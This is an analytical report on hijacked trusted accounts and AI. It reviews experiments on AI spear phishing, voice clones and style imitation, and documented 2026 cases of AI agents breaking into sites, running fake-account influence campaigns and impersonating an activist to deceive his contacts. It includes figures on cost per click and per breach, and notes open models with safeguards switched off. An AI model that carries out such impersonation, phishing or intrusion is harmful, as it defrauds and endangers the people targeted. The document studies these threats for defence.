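A news story on social media often carries the names of both the outlet and the person who shared it. The Media Insight Project, run by the American Press Institute and a research centre of the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago, tested which name matters more. In late 2016 it showed 1,489 American adults the same article about diabetes in a simulated Facebook post. Each participant saw it shared by a public figure, such as Oprah Winfrey or the US Surgeon General, whom they had earlier said they trusted or did not trust. The post credited the article to either the Associated Press or an invented website.

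When a trusted person shared the article, 52% of participants thought the Associated Press version got the facts right, and 49% thought the same of the version from the invented site. When a distrusted person shared the Associated Press version, only 32% did. About half the participants remembered who had shared the post, but only about two in ten remembered the outlet. People seem to misjudge what influences them. In an earlier survey, 66% of those who got news on Facebook said that trust in the original outlet affected them a lot, and 48% said the same about trust in the sharer. Sterrett, Malato and colleagues later published the research in a journal as *Who Shared It?* (2019).

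The comparison was uneven, though, because the experimenters set a trusted person against a distrusted one but a well-known outlet against an unknown one. Among people who distrusted the Associated Press, 34% thought its version was accurate, compared with 42% for the invented site and 47% among people who trusted the agency. Distrust therefore lowered belief more than trust raised it, at least for outlets.

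The same may be true of sharers. If so, much of the difference between 52% and 32% came from people rejecting a sharer they disliked. No one in the experiment saw the article from a stranger, so it doesn't show how much better a trusted person does than a stranger, which a hijacker needs to know when deciding whether to steal an account.

Janssen and van Gog (2023), in *Disentangling the effects of message content and message sharer on students' views*, found that both the content of political misinformation and the politician who shared it affected what students thought of it. Whatever their own politics, the students rated misinformation as more accurate when a left-wing politician shared it.

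### How the surveys differ from a hijacking

Followers of a hijacked account know how its owner usually behaves. Pamela Wood's readers expected reporting on Maryland politics, so a video about Ukraine might have seemed strange to them. Survey participants had no such history with the sender, and Vaccari and colleagues even blurred the name and picture of the person who had supposedly forwarded the message. The news experiments therefore don't show how much credibility an account loses when it posts something out of character. The closest evidence is the misdirected emails in Indiana, which concern passwords rather than news.

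The surveys also removed time pressure. Participants in the WhatsApp experiment had to stay on the message for at least 30 seconds, far longer than most people spend on a post. This could bias the result in either direction, because extra time gives people more chance to notice both problems with the claim and the BBC logo, which they might scroll past in real life. Asking people whether a message is accurate, which doesn't happen on a real feed, can also make them more careful.

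Participants also had no money at stake, and most of the researchers recorded what people said they would do, not what they actually did. Having money at stake might make people more cautious, or it might make them act before checking because they fear missing an opportunity.

An average rise of a quarter of a point could mean that almost everyone became slightly less doubtful, which a propagandist might want, or that a few people became certain, which is all a scammer needs. The cryptocurrency livestreams, for example, made money from about one victim in every 25,000 views. An experiment with 2,580 participants cannot measure a response that rare.

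A stolen account can also be valuable because it reaches its owner's audience, even if a trusted sender has only a small effect on belief. The experimenters showed every message to every participant, so they did not measure the value of that reach.

### Trust in the owner afterwards

No published experiment appears to have tested how followers react to a hijacked account, or whether they trust its owner less once they know about the hijacking. The best available evidence is that most victims of the 2013 Twitter takeovers lost followers. But people may unfollow an account because it sent them spam and still trust its owner as much as before.

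In the Indiana experiment, some students raised the alarm by contacting the friends whose names were on the emails, and some of those friends then thought their computers had a virus. The researchers did not count these contacts or ask whether anybody trusted the friend less. Victims may keep quiet out of embarrassment. The researchers' public blog about the experiment attracted 440 posts in three days, but nobody on it admitted to entering a password.

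Public replies that express doubt may protect later readers less than one would hope. In another experiment, with 730 people, Traberg and colleagues put comments under false headlines. Headlines with comments that cast doubt on them were not significantly less believable than headlines with no comments. But these comments only hinted at disbelief, and none said that someone had hijacked the account. A reply that said so might work better, because it would give readers a specific reason to ignore the post.

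For a news organisation, any loss of trust probably depends on whether readers blame it for the hijacking. Traders accepted denials from Associated Press journalists within minutes of the 2013 hijacking, which suggests they distinguished the agency from the hijacker. Readers who never hear that an account was hijacked have no reason to make that distinction. Those who do hear may still blame the owner for careless security, or suspect that "I was hacked" is an excuse.

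Researchers could separate these reactions without hijacking an account. They could show participants a false post from an invented news account, then tell one group that hackers wrote it, tell another that the newsroom made a mistake, and tell a third nothing. Comparing how much each group trusts the account's next, accurate post would show how much trust the owner loses after a hijacking and how much of it an explanation can restore.

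## Experiments on AI phishing and imitation of real people

The researchers in Indiana wrote one phishing message and changed only the name on it. An AI agent that attacked trusted accounts would have to write a different message for each target and, after a takeover, write and perhaps speak like the account's owner. Researchers have mostly tested these abilities separately. In their experiments, AI models were good at personalised phishing and at copying voices, but most could not copy an ordinary person's writing style.

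### Personalised phishing

Spear phishing is phishing tailored to one recipient, using details of that person's life or work. Each message used to take a skilled person time to write. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether AI could do the work alone. The study's AI tool gathered information about each target, built a profile and wrote the email. Its emails got 54% of recipients to click the link, the same share as emails written by human experts. The rate was 56% when a person helped the AI, and 12% in a control group that received arbitrary phishing emails. The journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), reports that the tool's profiles were accurate in 88% of cases.

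The experiment had only 101 participants. If the four groups were about equal, each had roughly 25 people, and the true rate for the AI emails could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 73%. The groups were too small to determine whether the AI equalled the experts.

Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test at TU Braunschweig, a German university, for *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*. They sent phishing emails to 7,741 employees as part of the university's routine security training. They first searched the web for each person's email address and found public information about 4,010 people. For most of these, AI models summarised the results in a profile and wrote an email from an invented contact, often about a conference or a possible collaboration. For 100 others, a phishing researcher had five minutes to read about each person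 and two minutes to write the email. Everyone else got a generic message, either a password-reset email written by a person or a survey invitation written by AI.

| Type of email | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised by AI | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Personalised by a human expert | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Generic, written by AI | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Generic, written by a person | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |

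Czybik and colleagues give 10.0% for the first group because they divided its clicks by the number of emails sent rather than delivered. They conclude that AI personalisation almost tripled the click rate. This probably overstates the benefit, because most people in the generic groups had no public profile, and people with profiles were more likely to click on generic messages too. About 600 people with profiles received a generic message, and about 6% of them clicked. Among people with profiles, then, personalisation raised the click rate from about 6% to 10%.

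Even that difference may not come entirely from the personal details. A conference invitation might attract more clicks than a password reset whether or not it mentions the reader's research, and the staff had seen similar password-reset emails in earlier training.

Only 6.3% of the people with the most public information online clicked on the AI's emails, compared with more than 12% of those with less. Generic messages worked almost as well on the first group, with click rates between 5% and 6%. When the models had a lot of material, they paraphrased more and kept fewer specific facts, which made the emails vaguer. This matters for trusted accounts because journalists, officials and prominent academics tend to have long public records.

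A stronger model might choose better details. Czybik and colleagues used small models they could run on their own hardware, and in an informal trial ChatGPT produced better profiles. The human expert, who had the same limit of five web pages per person, did much better than the AI. No trial of similar size appears to have measured click rates for the strongest models of late 2026.

AI's clearest advantage was cost. Producing 4,010 personalised emails took about 50 hours on one graphics processor and cost about $120, or three cents per email. At the measured click rate, each click cost about 30 cents. The human expert needed nearly 12 hours for 100 emails, or about half an hour per click. These figures exclude the costs of building the system and setting up false sender addresses, which an attacker can spread over thousands of targets.

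Not everyone who clicks on a phishing link loses their account. The link in Braunschweig led to a lesson about phishing and, unlike the experiment on students in Indiana, didn't ask for a password. In a real attack, some people who clicked would notice that the login page was false or be unable to use their passkey on it. However, the university had warned staff a week earlier that a phishing exercise was coming, which probably reduced the number of clicks. It had also exempted the emails from its spam filter, but that may have mattered little, because its security systems flagged only one of 3,949 emails in the researchers' test.

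All these emails appeared to come from strangers or unfamiliar organisations. A hijacker who controls one employee's account can write to colleagues from it, which security researchers call lateral phishing. Czybik and colleagues cite a university experiment by Bethany and colleagues, with 9,129 participants, in which AI-written lateral phishing messages could match human-written ones.

People's ratings of phishing emails also suggest that a believable sender helps the attacker. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants found AI-written emails less suspicious than real phishing emails collected by an industry group. Among the 35 AI emails, those with more credible senders tended to seem less suspicious (a correlation of −0.44), as did those with more personal messages (−0.49). But participants only rated the emails, and people may click on a message they would rate as suspicious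 in a study.

### Cloned voices

A cloned voice can fail to fool a listener because it sounds artificial or because it sounds like somebody else. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) tested for both problems, using a commercial service to clone the voices of 220 Americans.

In the first test, 304 people heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking. The median listener said yes to 83% of the pairs that combined a real voice with its clone, compared with 100% of the pairs of real clips from one speaker and 11% of the pairs from two people with similar voices. In the second test, 300 people heard single clips and judged whether each was real or AI-generated. They were right about 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices, where guessing would give 50%.

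Clones of public figures were less convincing in Tang and Groh's *VIPBench* (2026), a set of almost 125,000 judgements by 1,290 listeners. Listeners judged a clone and a real recording to be the same person 59% of the time. But they matched two real recordings of the same speaker only 69% of the time, so the clones did just ten percentage points worse than the actual speaker. The real recordings came from different interviews and podcasts, whereas Barrington's speakers recorded all of theirs through one web application, which may explain why her listeners matched real recordings more easily.

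Scam calls may be harder to judge than ordinary speech. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), 22 people listened to 16 clips of scam calls and classified 37.5% correctly, which is worse than chance. With so few clips, though, a handful of misleading ones could have produced that score.

Listeners have also begun to doubt real voices. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, ran an online game in which 1,768 people tried to tell real speech from fakes made by 138 speech systems, and compared the results with those of a similar game from 2021. Players recognised fakes about as well as before (71%, down from 73%), but recognised only 61% of those from commercial services. Their accuracy on real speech fell further, from 73% to 64%.

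Müller and Choong interpret this as growing suspicion, but part of the fall may have occurred because the real recordings came from different collections in the two years. If suspicion is growing, followers may doubt a genuine voice message in which the owner of a hijacked account explains what happened.

Players in the game also knew that many of the clips would be fake. Someone who answers a call that seems to be from a relative has no such warning and may be frightened. Laboratory accuracy therefore probably overestimates how often people would notice a clone in an ordinary call, although a real call lets them ask questions only the relative could answer.

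### Whether knowing the speaker helps

Most of these listeners were judging strangers' voices, whereas a scammer who clones a voice usually wants to fool someone who knows it. In *VIPBench*, listeners failed to name the speaker in 78% of trials, and Tang and Groh do not report how well listeners judged clones of speakers they recognised.

The few direct tests disagree on whether knowing a voice helps people detect a clone of it. López-Jareño, Romero and colleagues (2025), in *Perception of Audio Deepfakes in Spanish and Japanese*, asked 28 Spanish speakers to judge whether interviews with Spanish celebrities were real or cloned. The listeners were right 77% of the time when they knew the voice and 74% when they did not, a difference that chance could easily explain. The same paper cites an earlier survey of 200 people in which accuracy was about 80% for familiar voices and about 50% for unfamiliar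 ones.

*Synthetic celebs fabricated family*, an article from the British security research centre CREST, describes a preliminary experiment with 120 people in which fame seemed to make AI clips harder to detect. Participants recognised 63% of the AI clips of Donald Trump as AI-generated, and about 73% of those of Linus Sebastian, who has a smaller following. One listener decided that the speaker must really be Trump because he sounded like an "idiot". The experiment used only two speakers, so the difference could also come from one clone being better than the other.

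Testing people with imitations of celebrities is a poor substitute for testing them with imitations of friends or colleagues. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) cites an experiment in which listeners heard the cloned voice of a professor they knew and correctly recognised the clone only 37% of the time.

Friends may still notice that a cloned voice sounds slightly wrong. In *Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices*, 47 people rated clones of a friend's voice as less trustworthy than recordings of it, or about as trustworthy, while strangers tended to rate the clones as more trustworthy than the recordings. These were ratings of how a voice sounded, and a person who notices a small difference may blame a bad phone line.

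*It Really Worked!* has the most realistic design. It simulated scam calls to 14 people, using the cloned voice of a friend or relative and a trusted caller ID. The study was meant to record how people experienced such a call, and the group is too small to estimate how many people would be fooled. Until someone runs a larger test with families or colleagues, it is unsafe to assume that knowing a voice protects the listener.

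### Fake video

Viewers of a video can check the face and lips as well as the voice. Barrington and colleagues note that people were only slightly better than chance at recognising fakes in some studies of talking faces, but at least 80% accurate in Groh and colleagues' large study of political speeches. Participants in that study did worse when they heard only the sound. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) reports a lower accuracy from the same research, about 72%, for fakes with computer-generated voices.

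Some Matryoshka videos switch from a real celebrity clip to stock footage, so viewers then have only the cloned voice to judge. These results suggest that judging a voice alone is harder.

A combined analysis of 56 studies with 86,155 participants, cited by Müller and Choong, found that people detected deepfakes of all kinds with 55.5% accuracy. This average covers fakes of very different quality, so it is a poor predictor of accuracy on any one video. In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) found that people were better than chance at recognising both AI faces and AI voices, but that skill with one did not carry over to the other.

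Results from recorded speeches also provide little evidence about live video calls. A fake caller has to respond without delay, which could expose the deception, but the victim cannot replay a suspicious moment.

### Writing in the owner's style

A hijacker who wants to keep using an account has to sound like its owner. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) tested six AI models on this kind of imitation. For each of 100 Amazon customers, they gave the models three of the customer's product reviews and asked for new reviews of a different kind of product in the same style. Each model wrote 400 reviews in total.

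To judge the results, the researchers used software that converts a text's style into a long list of numbers. They compared two texts by their cosine distance:

*distance = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)*

Here *a* and *b* are the lists for the two texts, *a · b* multiplies them number by number and adds the results, and *|a|* and *|b|* are their lengths when each list is treated as an arrow in space. The distance is 0 when the arrows point in the same direction. On average, two real reviews were 0.20 apart if the same customer wrote them and 0.37 apart if different customers did. Gupta and Ishihara counted an imitation as successful if its distance from the customer's real reviews was below 0.265, the value that best separated same-customer pairs from different-customer pairs.

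| Model | Average distance | Successful imitations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.30 | 32.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.38 | 2.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.49 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 | 0.44 to 0.48 | 0% |

Imitations by models other than Gemini were on average at least as far from the customer's style as another customer's reviews would be. Detailed style instructions made little difference for most models.

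Gemini did better partly by copying. In each set of 200 reviews, about 700 sentences exactly matched the customer's own. The customers had repeated only 58 sentences from one half of their reviews to the other. Copying may fool software, but it is of limited use to a propagandist because the account owner's old sentences do not contain the new false claim. A scammer writing to the owner's friends may benefit more, since a familiar greeting or joke could make a request for money seem genuine.

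More determined attackers may do better. Gupta and Ishihara cite research by Alperin and colleagues, who used more strategic methods with openly available models and fooled authorship software in up to 78% of attempts. Simple requests to GPT-4o, a model from 2024, did not fool such software in Zeng and Nini's *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (2026). Gupta and Ishihara also cite a study by Wang and colleagues in which models imitated news articles and emails better than blogs and forum posts, which are closer to what most people write on social media.

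The reviews were also about 700 words long, and a 20-word post gives software much less to measure. The researchers chose the 100 customers whose style varied least, and more consistent customers were easier to imitate. The models might therefore do worse with typical people, but the software would also be less certain about those people's genuine posts.

Followers don't compare texts the way software does, and according to Gupta and Ishihara, readers in some earlier experiments failed to notice when AI imitated a particular author. The hijackers on Bluesky needed even less skill, because their posts usually had only one sentence and a video, leaving little style to judge. Even a perfect imitation of Pamela Wood's prose wouldn't have made a post about Ukraine seem less out of character.

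Apparently no one has tested how long an AI could post from someone's account before followers noticed. An active owner would see posts they had not written, however good the imitation. Imitating the owner's style therefore matters most when the owner is absent or locked out, or when the hijacker sends private messages and then deletes them.

### Changing opinions in conversation

A hijacker could also use AI to argue with people who reply. The best evidence on whether this changes minds comes from trials in which people talk to an AI openly. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), 1,406 people each had one conversation with an AI, either about a universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) or about an unrelated topic. When the AI argued against people's views on basic income, their views moved by an average of 0.49 points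 on a five-point scale.

The same research included a field experiment on hidden persuasion. After eight weeks with a chatbot that covertly promoted a position, people's views had moved only about a tenth as far as in the open test. This may be because they paid less attention to the arguments than people in the open test, who had a whole conversation about one issue. Hijacked accounts also conceal who is trying to persuade, but the situations are not equivalent, because a chatbot lacks the reputation that an account has among its owner's friends.

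Much of AI's persuasive effect fades over time. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults talked to an AI about politics for an average of nine minutes, and between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained a month later. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) followed people for longer, and about 14% of the AI's effect on attitudes remained when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026. In a separate test with 2,888 people, the researchers compared Claude Opus 4.6 with professional charity fundraisers. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

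These participants had agreed to take part in a conversation, whereas most people who see a post scroll past it. In the *Levers* trials, conversation also persuaded people more than a fixed AI-written message, so an attacker who only publishes posts loses much of the benefit. An AI agent could help an attacker most by replying to many people at once, but these trials did not test replies that seemed to come from a friend or a trusted journalist.

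## AI agents in recorded attacks and influence operations

During 2026, more attackers let AI agents carry out break-ins, and groups in several countries let agents run networks of fake accounts. In the publicly reported cases, attackers who used agents to break into accounts wanted data or money, while agents that spread propaganda mostly used accounts that had never belonged to a real person.

### Counting AI-assisted attacks

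*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) is a public register of cyberattacks in which attackers used AI or are credibly suspected of using it. The security writer Daniel Miessler compiled it from published reports. It lists 289 attacks between January 2023 and 17 November 2026.

| Year | Reported attacks | Attacks in which AI did some of the work itself |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 |
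| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 |

The last column adds up to 92 attacks. The AI worked on its own in 25 of them and was semi-autonomous in 67. In the other 197 attacks, it only assisted a person, for example by cloning a voice or helping to write malicious software.

Miessler also grades the evidence that attackers used AI. An attack is rated "confirmed" (146 cases) if the AI company, the victim, a government or the main investigator has direct evidence, such as the attacker's recovered instructions to the model. It is rated "strong" (110 cases) if a credible security firm inferred the use of AI from traces such as code style. The remaining 33 are rated "suspected", meaning AI use is plausible but the evidence is thin or second-hand.

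The register counts published reports, so its growth does not measure the growth in attacks. Part of the rise from 80 to 177 may have come from more companies looking for AI in attacks and writing about it. The share of attacks in which AI did some of the work rose from 16% to 45%, which is harder to explain by extra reporting alone, although security firms may prefer to publicise the most autonomous cases. About 70% of the entries rely on a single independent publisher, so an exaggerated claim could easily go uncorrected. The register also misses attacks in which AI left no trace, such as a phishing email that a model wrote and a person sent.

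Better tools are one likely reason for the change. *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using* (Miessler, 2026) has a companion list of 154 free programs that connect an AI model to hacking software. Attackers have used 14 of them in real operations, and investigators have tied seven to confirmed breaches.

Few of the register's 32 incidents from 2023 and 2024 have much to do with social media, and none has a title that describes the takeover of a social media account. At least 11 involved the faked voice or face of a particular person, often a chief executive. An entry from March 2025 is unusual because the target was an AI agent. Someone got into the controls of aixbt, which posts about cryptocurrency on X, and made it send away about $100,000.

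Totals also depend on what counts as an AI incident. The AI Incident Database, a separate register, has an entry on the 2026 Instagram takeovers, in which the most important AI system was Meta's, not the hijackers'. Counting such cases together with attacks by AI agents would raise the total but make it unclear what the total measures.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found in November 2026 that AI-assisted attacks were faster and cheaper, but not novel. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, reached a similar conclusion in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) from different evidence, the customers it had banned between December 2025 and August 2026. The attackers relied on stolen passwords, phishing and outdated software, and none of the break-ins needed a technique new to defenders. If that is generally true, defences that worked against human attackers should still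 work, but owners have less time to put them in place.

### Break-ins that agents carried out

The best public figure for the cost of an AI-run break-in comes from a campaign against online shops and company websites that began on 25 September 2026. *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that one hacker used AI agents to attack more than 1,200 sites over several weeks and broke into about 100. The hacker spent about $5,000 on AI models, or roughly $50 per successful breach, including the cost of failed attempts.

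This price excludes the hacker's time, and some of the breaches may have been worth little. The farm equipment maker Deere said there was no sign that the hacker had reached sensitive information, and the appliance company SharkNinja said the affected site held none. But other people can use the same method. *Man Hires Swarm of AI Agents to Go on Epic Hacking Spree* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the researcher who discovered the campaign found several criminals using the same free tool, one of whom stole credit card details.

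In October, an agent also helped take over customers' accounts at OpenCode, an AI coding service. Forlini reports that the attack affected 1.4% of users and that some lost as much as $1,700. The hijackers wanted the money in the accounts rather than the owners' reputations.

Three of Anthropic's cases come closer to the hijacking of trusted accounts. The first involved a Russian-speaking group whose methods and targets fit those of Russian state espionage. It used AI at every stage of its operations, from finding targets to sorting stolen data, and people stepped in mainly to adjust the agents' instructions. The group linked victims' WhatsApp accounts to browsers it controlled and copied their conversations without alerting them. Its targets included at least two former senior Ukrainian officials. A spy who wants to keep reading an official's messages has good reason not to post in the official's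 name, because a post could reveal the intrusion.

In another case, a suspected affiliate of the extortion group ShinyHunters collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work. Like a stolen cookie, a login token can let a thief into an account without a password.

A French-speaking hacktivist, working alone, used AI agents against 42 European parties, media organisations, think tanks and their suppliers, and got into at least 14 of them. The hacktivist planted hidden code on one media outlet's website and used it to look for the logins of editorial staff, which a propagandist would need to publish under the outlet's name. Anthropic describes how the hacktivist stole and published personal data about people in a political movement, but does not mention any false news published in the editors' names.

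Anthropic found that even in the most automated operations, people still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. Several of the most serious break-ins came from operations in which a person directed every step, so more autonomous attacks are not necessarily more harmful.

### Fake accounts run by agents

*Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns*, a New York Times investigation (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, September 2026), reported that groups in Iran, China and Israel had deployed hundreds of agents on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok. The agents opened fake accounts and filled them with false posts about politics and current events. US officials told the newspaper that this was one of the first times agents based on Chinese models had handled every stage of a campaign.

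The groups used open models, which anyone can download, modify and run on their own computers. In most cases they had switched off the safeguards that normally stop a model from creating a fake account. Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, pointed out that no company can shut such a system down. No AI company can monitor its use either, so these campaigns would not appear in the threat reports that Anthropic and OpenAI publish about their own customers.

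Much of the evidence comes from anonymous officials, but an August report from Meta supports part of it. The company said it had seen Iranian and Israeli campaigns that used AI, and described systems that could produce and distribute content "with minimal human intervention".

The Iranian accounts posed as ordinary Americans living in big cities. They posted memes and criticism of the Republican Party, and tagged journalists and politicians. *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), a reprint of the investigation, reports that they drew nearly 80,000 followers during the first half of the year. That is a large audience for accounts that started with none, but the SEC's account alone had more than seven times as many followers when hijackers posted from it. The figure doesn't show how many followers were real, how many followed several of the accounts, or how many saw any given post.

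Officials traced one of the two Israeli campaigns to IntelEye, a Tel Aviv company whose founders had worked for the spyware maker NSO Group. Its agents left comments both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu on posts about Israel's coming election. The company denies running influence campaigns and says it was testing how people could misuse models with weak safeguards. Posting on both sides would be consistent with either a test or a campaign meant to inflame an argument.

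A US official said AI agents had created thousands of accounts, but IntelEye co-founder Maor Sellek said the company had bought 10,000 existing accounts and then handed them over to agents, according to The Jerusalem Post, citing the *NYT*. Only about 1,000 of the accounts worked, and Sellek said the agents had not been very successful at increasing engagement.

If nine out of ten purchased accounts were useless, finding working accounts was harder than finding something to post. Hijacking is one way to get working accounts. Some accounts for sale may also be stolen, as ProPublica suspected of accounts in the Chinese network it studied in 2020. A campaign that buys accounts can then end up using hijacked ones without hijacking any itself.

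### How many people the campaigns reached

AI companies and outside researchers often rate influence operations on the six-category Breakout Scale. Category One covers content that stays within one community on one platform. An operation in Category Two has spread to several platforms or communities but has not clearly caught on outside its own network. Higher categories require signs that it has caught on with outsiders, then coverage in established media, and eventually an effect on policy or public life.

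| Operation | What it produced | Known reach | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenyan political campaign | Batches of 50 tweets | Category One; no real audience found | Anthropic |
| LKM Company, a French advertising agency | At least 8,913 articles on about 70 fake news sites | Category Two; little engagement | Anthropic |
| Turkish company's platform aimed at Malaysia | About 1,000 fake X accounts and a fake news site | Category Two | Anthropic |
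| Fake news for rural Bangladesh | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories | Category Three; videos on several channels | Anthropic |
| Russian operation in the Central African Republic | Daily material for a radio station | Category Four; broadcast on FM radio | Anthropic |
| International Burke Institute | Posts promoting a supposed think tank | Low Category Three; few views per post | OpenAI |

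OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that the company banned a group of Russian users who had been using ChatGPT to promote the Burke Institute, a think tank whose supposed researchers included people with no connection to it. Reviewers checked 36 articles on the institute's website and found that the operators had copied 34 of them from elsewhere. The operators had attributed one, on migration, to an Australian professor of food science. The operation's Telegram channels did better than its other accounts and generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

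AI had only a small part in this. The operators used ChatGPT for social media posts, replies and logos, but the institute's credibility came from real scholars' names and copied research. Like hijackers, the operators relied on other people's reputations, but they didn't need to break into anyone's account.

Iranian operations have used AI in a similar way for some time. OpenAI's *STORM-2035* (2025) describes users who prompted ChatGPT in Persian to write short comments in English and Spanish. Accounts posing as residents of the countries concerned then posted the comments on X. OpenAI had banned the same operation in August 2024, but it later resumed.

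By 2026, staff at three Iranian state-aligned institutions were using Claude for office work as well as propaganda. They used it to write campaign plans, manuals and lists of targets. Anthropic put their combined activity in Category Three because channels aligned with Iran's Revolutionary Guards had distributed some of the material.

Chinese operations had little success either. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers two groups of accounts that probably came from China. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation that used ChatGPT* (2026) describes the effect of a campaign against American data centres as "basically nothing".

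These results may understate how effective AI propaganda can be, because the companies often find an operation before it has had time to gather an audience, and they have a commercial interest in reporting that they stopped it early. Anthropic's cases can still be compared with each other, because the company rated nearly all of them on the same scale. The widest real audiences belonged to radio and television stations that already had listeners and viewers, while the French agency published thousands of articles in about 20 languages and reached almost nobody.

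### Impersonating officials

An attacker can also avoid building an audience by imitating a known person. In mid-June 2025, someone opened an account on the messaging app Signal with the display name "Marco.Rubio@state.gov". Posing as the US Secretary of State, they contacted at least five people, including three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress. At least two received AI-generated voice messages imitating Rubio. On 3 July, the State Department warned its diplomats in a cable, which the Washington Post made public a few days later.

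The State Department thought the impostor probably wanted information or access to accounts. A US official told the Associated Press that the attempts had failed and were not very sophisticated. The impostor had typed in the display name, and Signal had not checked it. A cloned voice could make the name more believable, since many people have heard Rubio speak and few would know his private number.

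The FBI had warned in May 2025 about messages of this kind, both texts and AI-generated voice messages, that seemed to come from senior US officials. After some friendly conversation, the impostors sent a link that supposedly moved the discussion to another app but could give them access to the victim's account. In December 2025 the FBI said that such activity went back to at least 2023 and that impostors had also posed as White House officials and members of Congress.

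Impersonation can be the first step in a takeover. An impostor who gets an official's account or contact list can then message people who know that official. The Syrian Electronic Army used the same method when it phished the Associated Press from a real refugee agency account. AI lets impostors fake a voice and makes it easier to write to many people at once.

In other cases, the evidence that AI was used is uncertain. In September 2024, US Senator Ben Cardin joined a video call with someone who looked and sounded like Dmytro Kuleba, until recently Ukraine's foreign minister. Cardin became suspicious and ended the call after the caller asked loaded questions about the US election. In early 2025, fraudsters using the voice of Italy's defence minister, Guido Crosetto, asked wealthy Italians for money to free kidnapped journalists. The businessman Massimo Moratti sent nearly a million euros,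 which police later froze. Victims can report that a voice sounded right but can't tell how the caller produced it, and Miessler grades both cases only as "suspected".

The two outcomes also suggest that noticing an unusual request may help protect people. Cardin noticed what the caller asked, not a flaw in the picture. Moratti had less to notice, because a defence minister could plausibly make the secret and urgent request he received.

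### Has one system done both?

No single AI system in these cases both took over trusted accounts and ran propaganda from them. Hijackers on Bluesky did both, but there is no evidence that AI broke into the accounts. The Russian spies automated much of the takeover of WhatsApp accounts, then used the accounts to read messages. The Iranian, Chinese and Israeli campaigns automated posting, but from fake or purchased accounts.

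The closest case is an impersonation that Anthropic linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (MEK), an exiled opposition group. The operators had an AI agent copy the personal Telegram account of a real activist. The agent read about 8,400 of his posts to learn his style, and the operators told it that it was now him. It then held live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently did not know they were talking to an AI. The impersonation accounts also sent an invented news headline to more than 30 people at once.

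Anthropic calls this cloning and impersonation, and does not report a break-in to the activist's real account. The operation otherwise resembles what an agent could do with a hijacked account. The operators also analysed nearly 52,000 archived messages to build profiles of dozens of people in Iran, where a record of someone's political views can endanger them. These people could be seriously harmed even though Anthropic rated the operation's public reach as only Category Two.

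No recorded case has agents both hijacking accounts and writing propaganda for them, probably because few attackers have had a reason to combine the two. Agents have already done each part separately, and one operator could connect them. But criminals can make money from an account without writing propaganda, and propagandists can get accounts from a list of leaked passwords or from a seller. Investigators might also miss a combined case, because a platform can see the logins and posts, but only the AI company, if one is involved, can see that a model was behind them.

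### Which stages agents make cheaper

Choosing targets now takes much less work. The MEK operation collected material from more than 500 social media channels and sorted people in Iran by city, age, occupation and political views. An Iranian surveillance unit had Claude analyse hundreds of thousands of posts and ended up with 39 opposition accounts to monitor. Doing this by hand would take a team and a great deal of reading. A hijacker could use the same methods to find accounts with an influential audience and an owner who rarely logs in.

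How much agents help attackers gain access depends on the method. They add little to trying leaked passwords, which was already almost free. They help more when each victim is different. In the Braunschweig experiment, agents could research a person and write a tailored email for about three cents. They can also look for weaknesses in an unfamiliar website. The figure of $50 per breach applies to websites, many of them probably poorly defended. Nobody has published a comparable price for breaking into an account on a large social network, which has its own security staff and monitors unusual logins.

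Chatbots had already made writing easy before agents existed. The Kenyan operator still chose the message and pasted in the topics, then used Claude to write 50 versions that looked like the opinions of 50 people. It is less certain that an agent can sound like a particular account owner. Most models did this badly in the laboratory when they had three product reviews to learn from, but the MEK's agent had thousands of the activist's posts. Anthropic does not say whether any of the activist's contacts became suspicious.

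Agents save less work at the posting stage than the numbers of accounts suggest, because ordinary software has posted in bulk for years. In the Malaysian operation, the operators used Claude to write much of the software that ran their thousand accounts and made each seem active for a while before they used the account for politics. Setting up a network this way takes less work, but once the software exists, it can post without an agent.

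The biggest change is that AI agents can answer people. A script can't hold a convincing conversation, and hiring people who can is expensive, particularly in a foreign language. Anthropic describes a Chinese-speaking operator who knew no Arabic and used Claude to recruit informants in Syria. Claude drafted messages in the local dialect and translated the replies as they arrived. If friends of a hijacked account's owner asked whether a strange post was genuine, an agent could reassure all of them within seconds.

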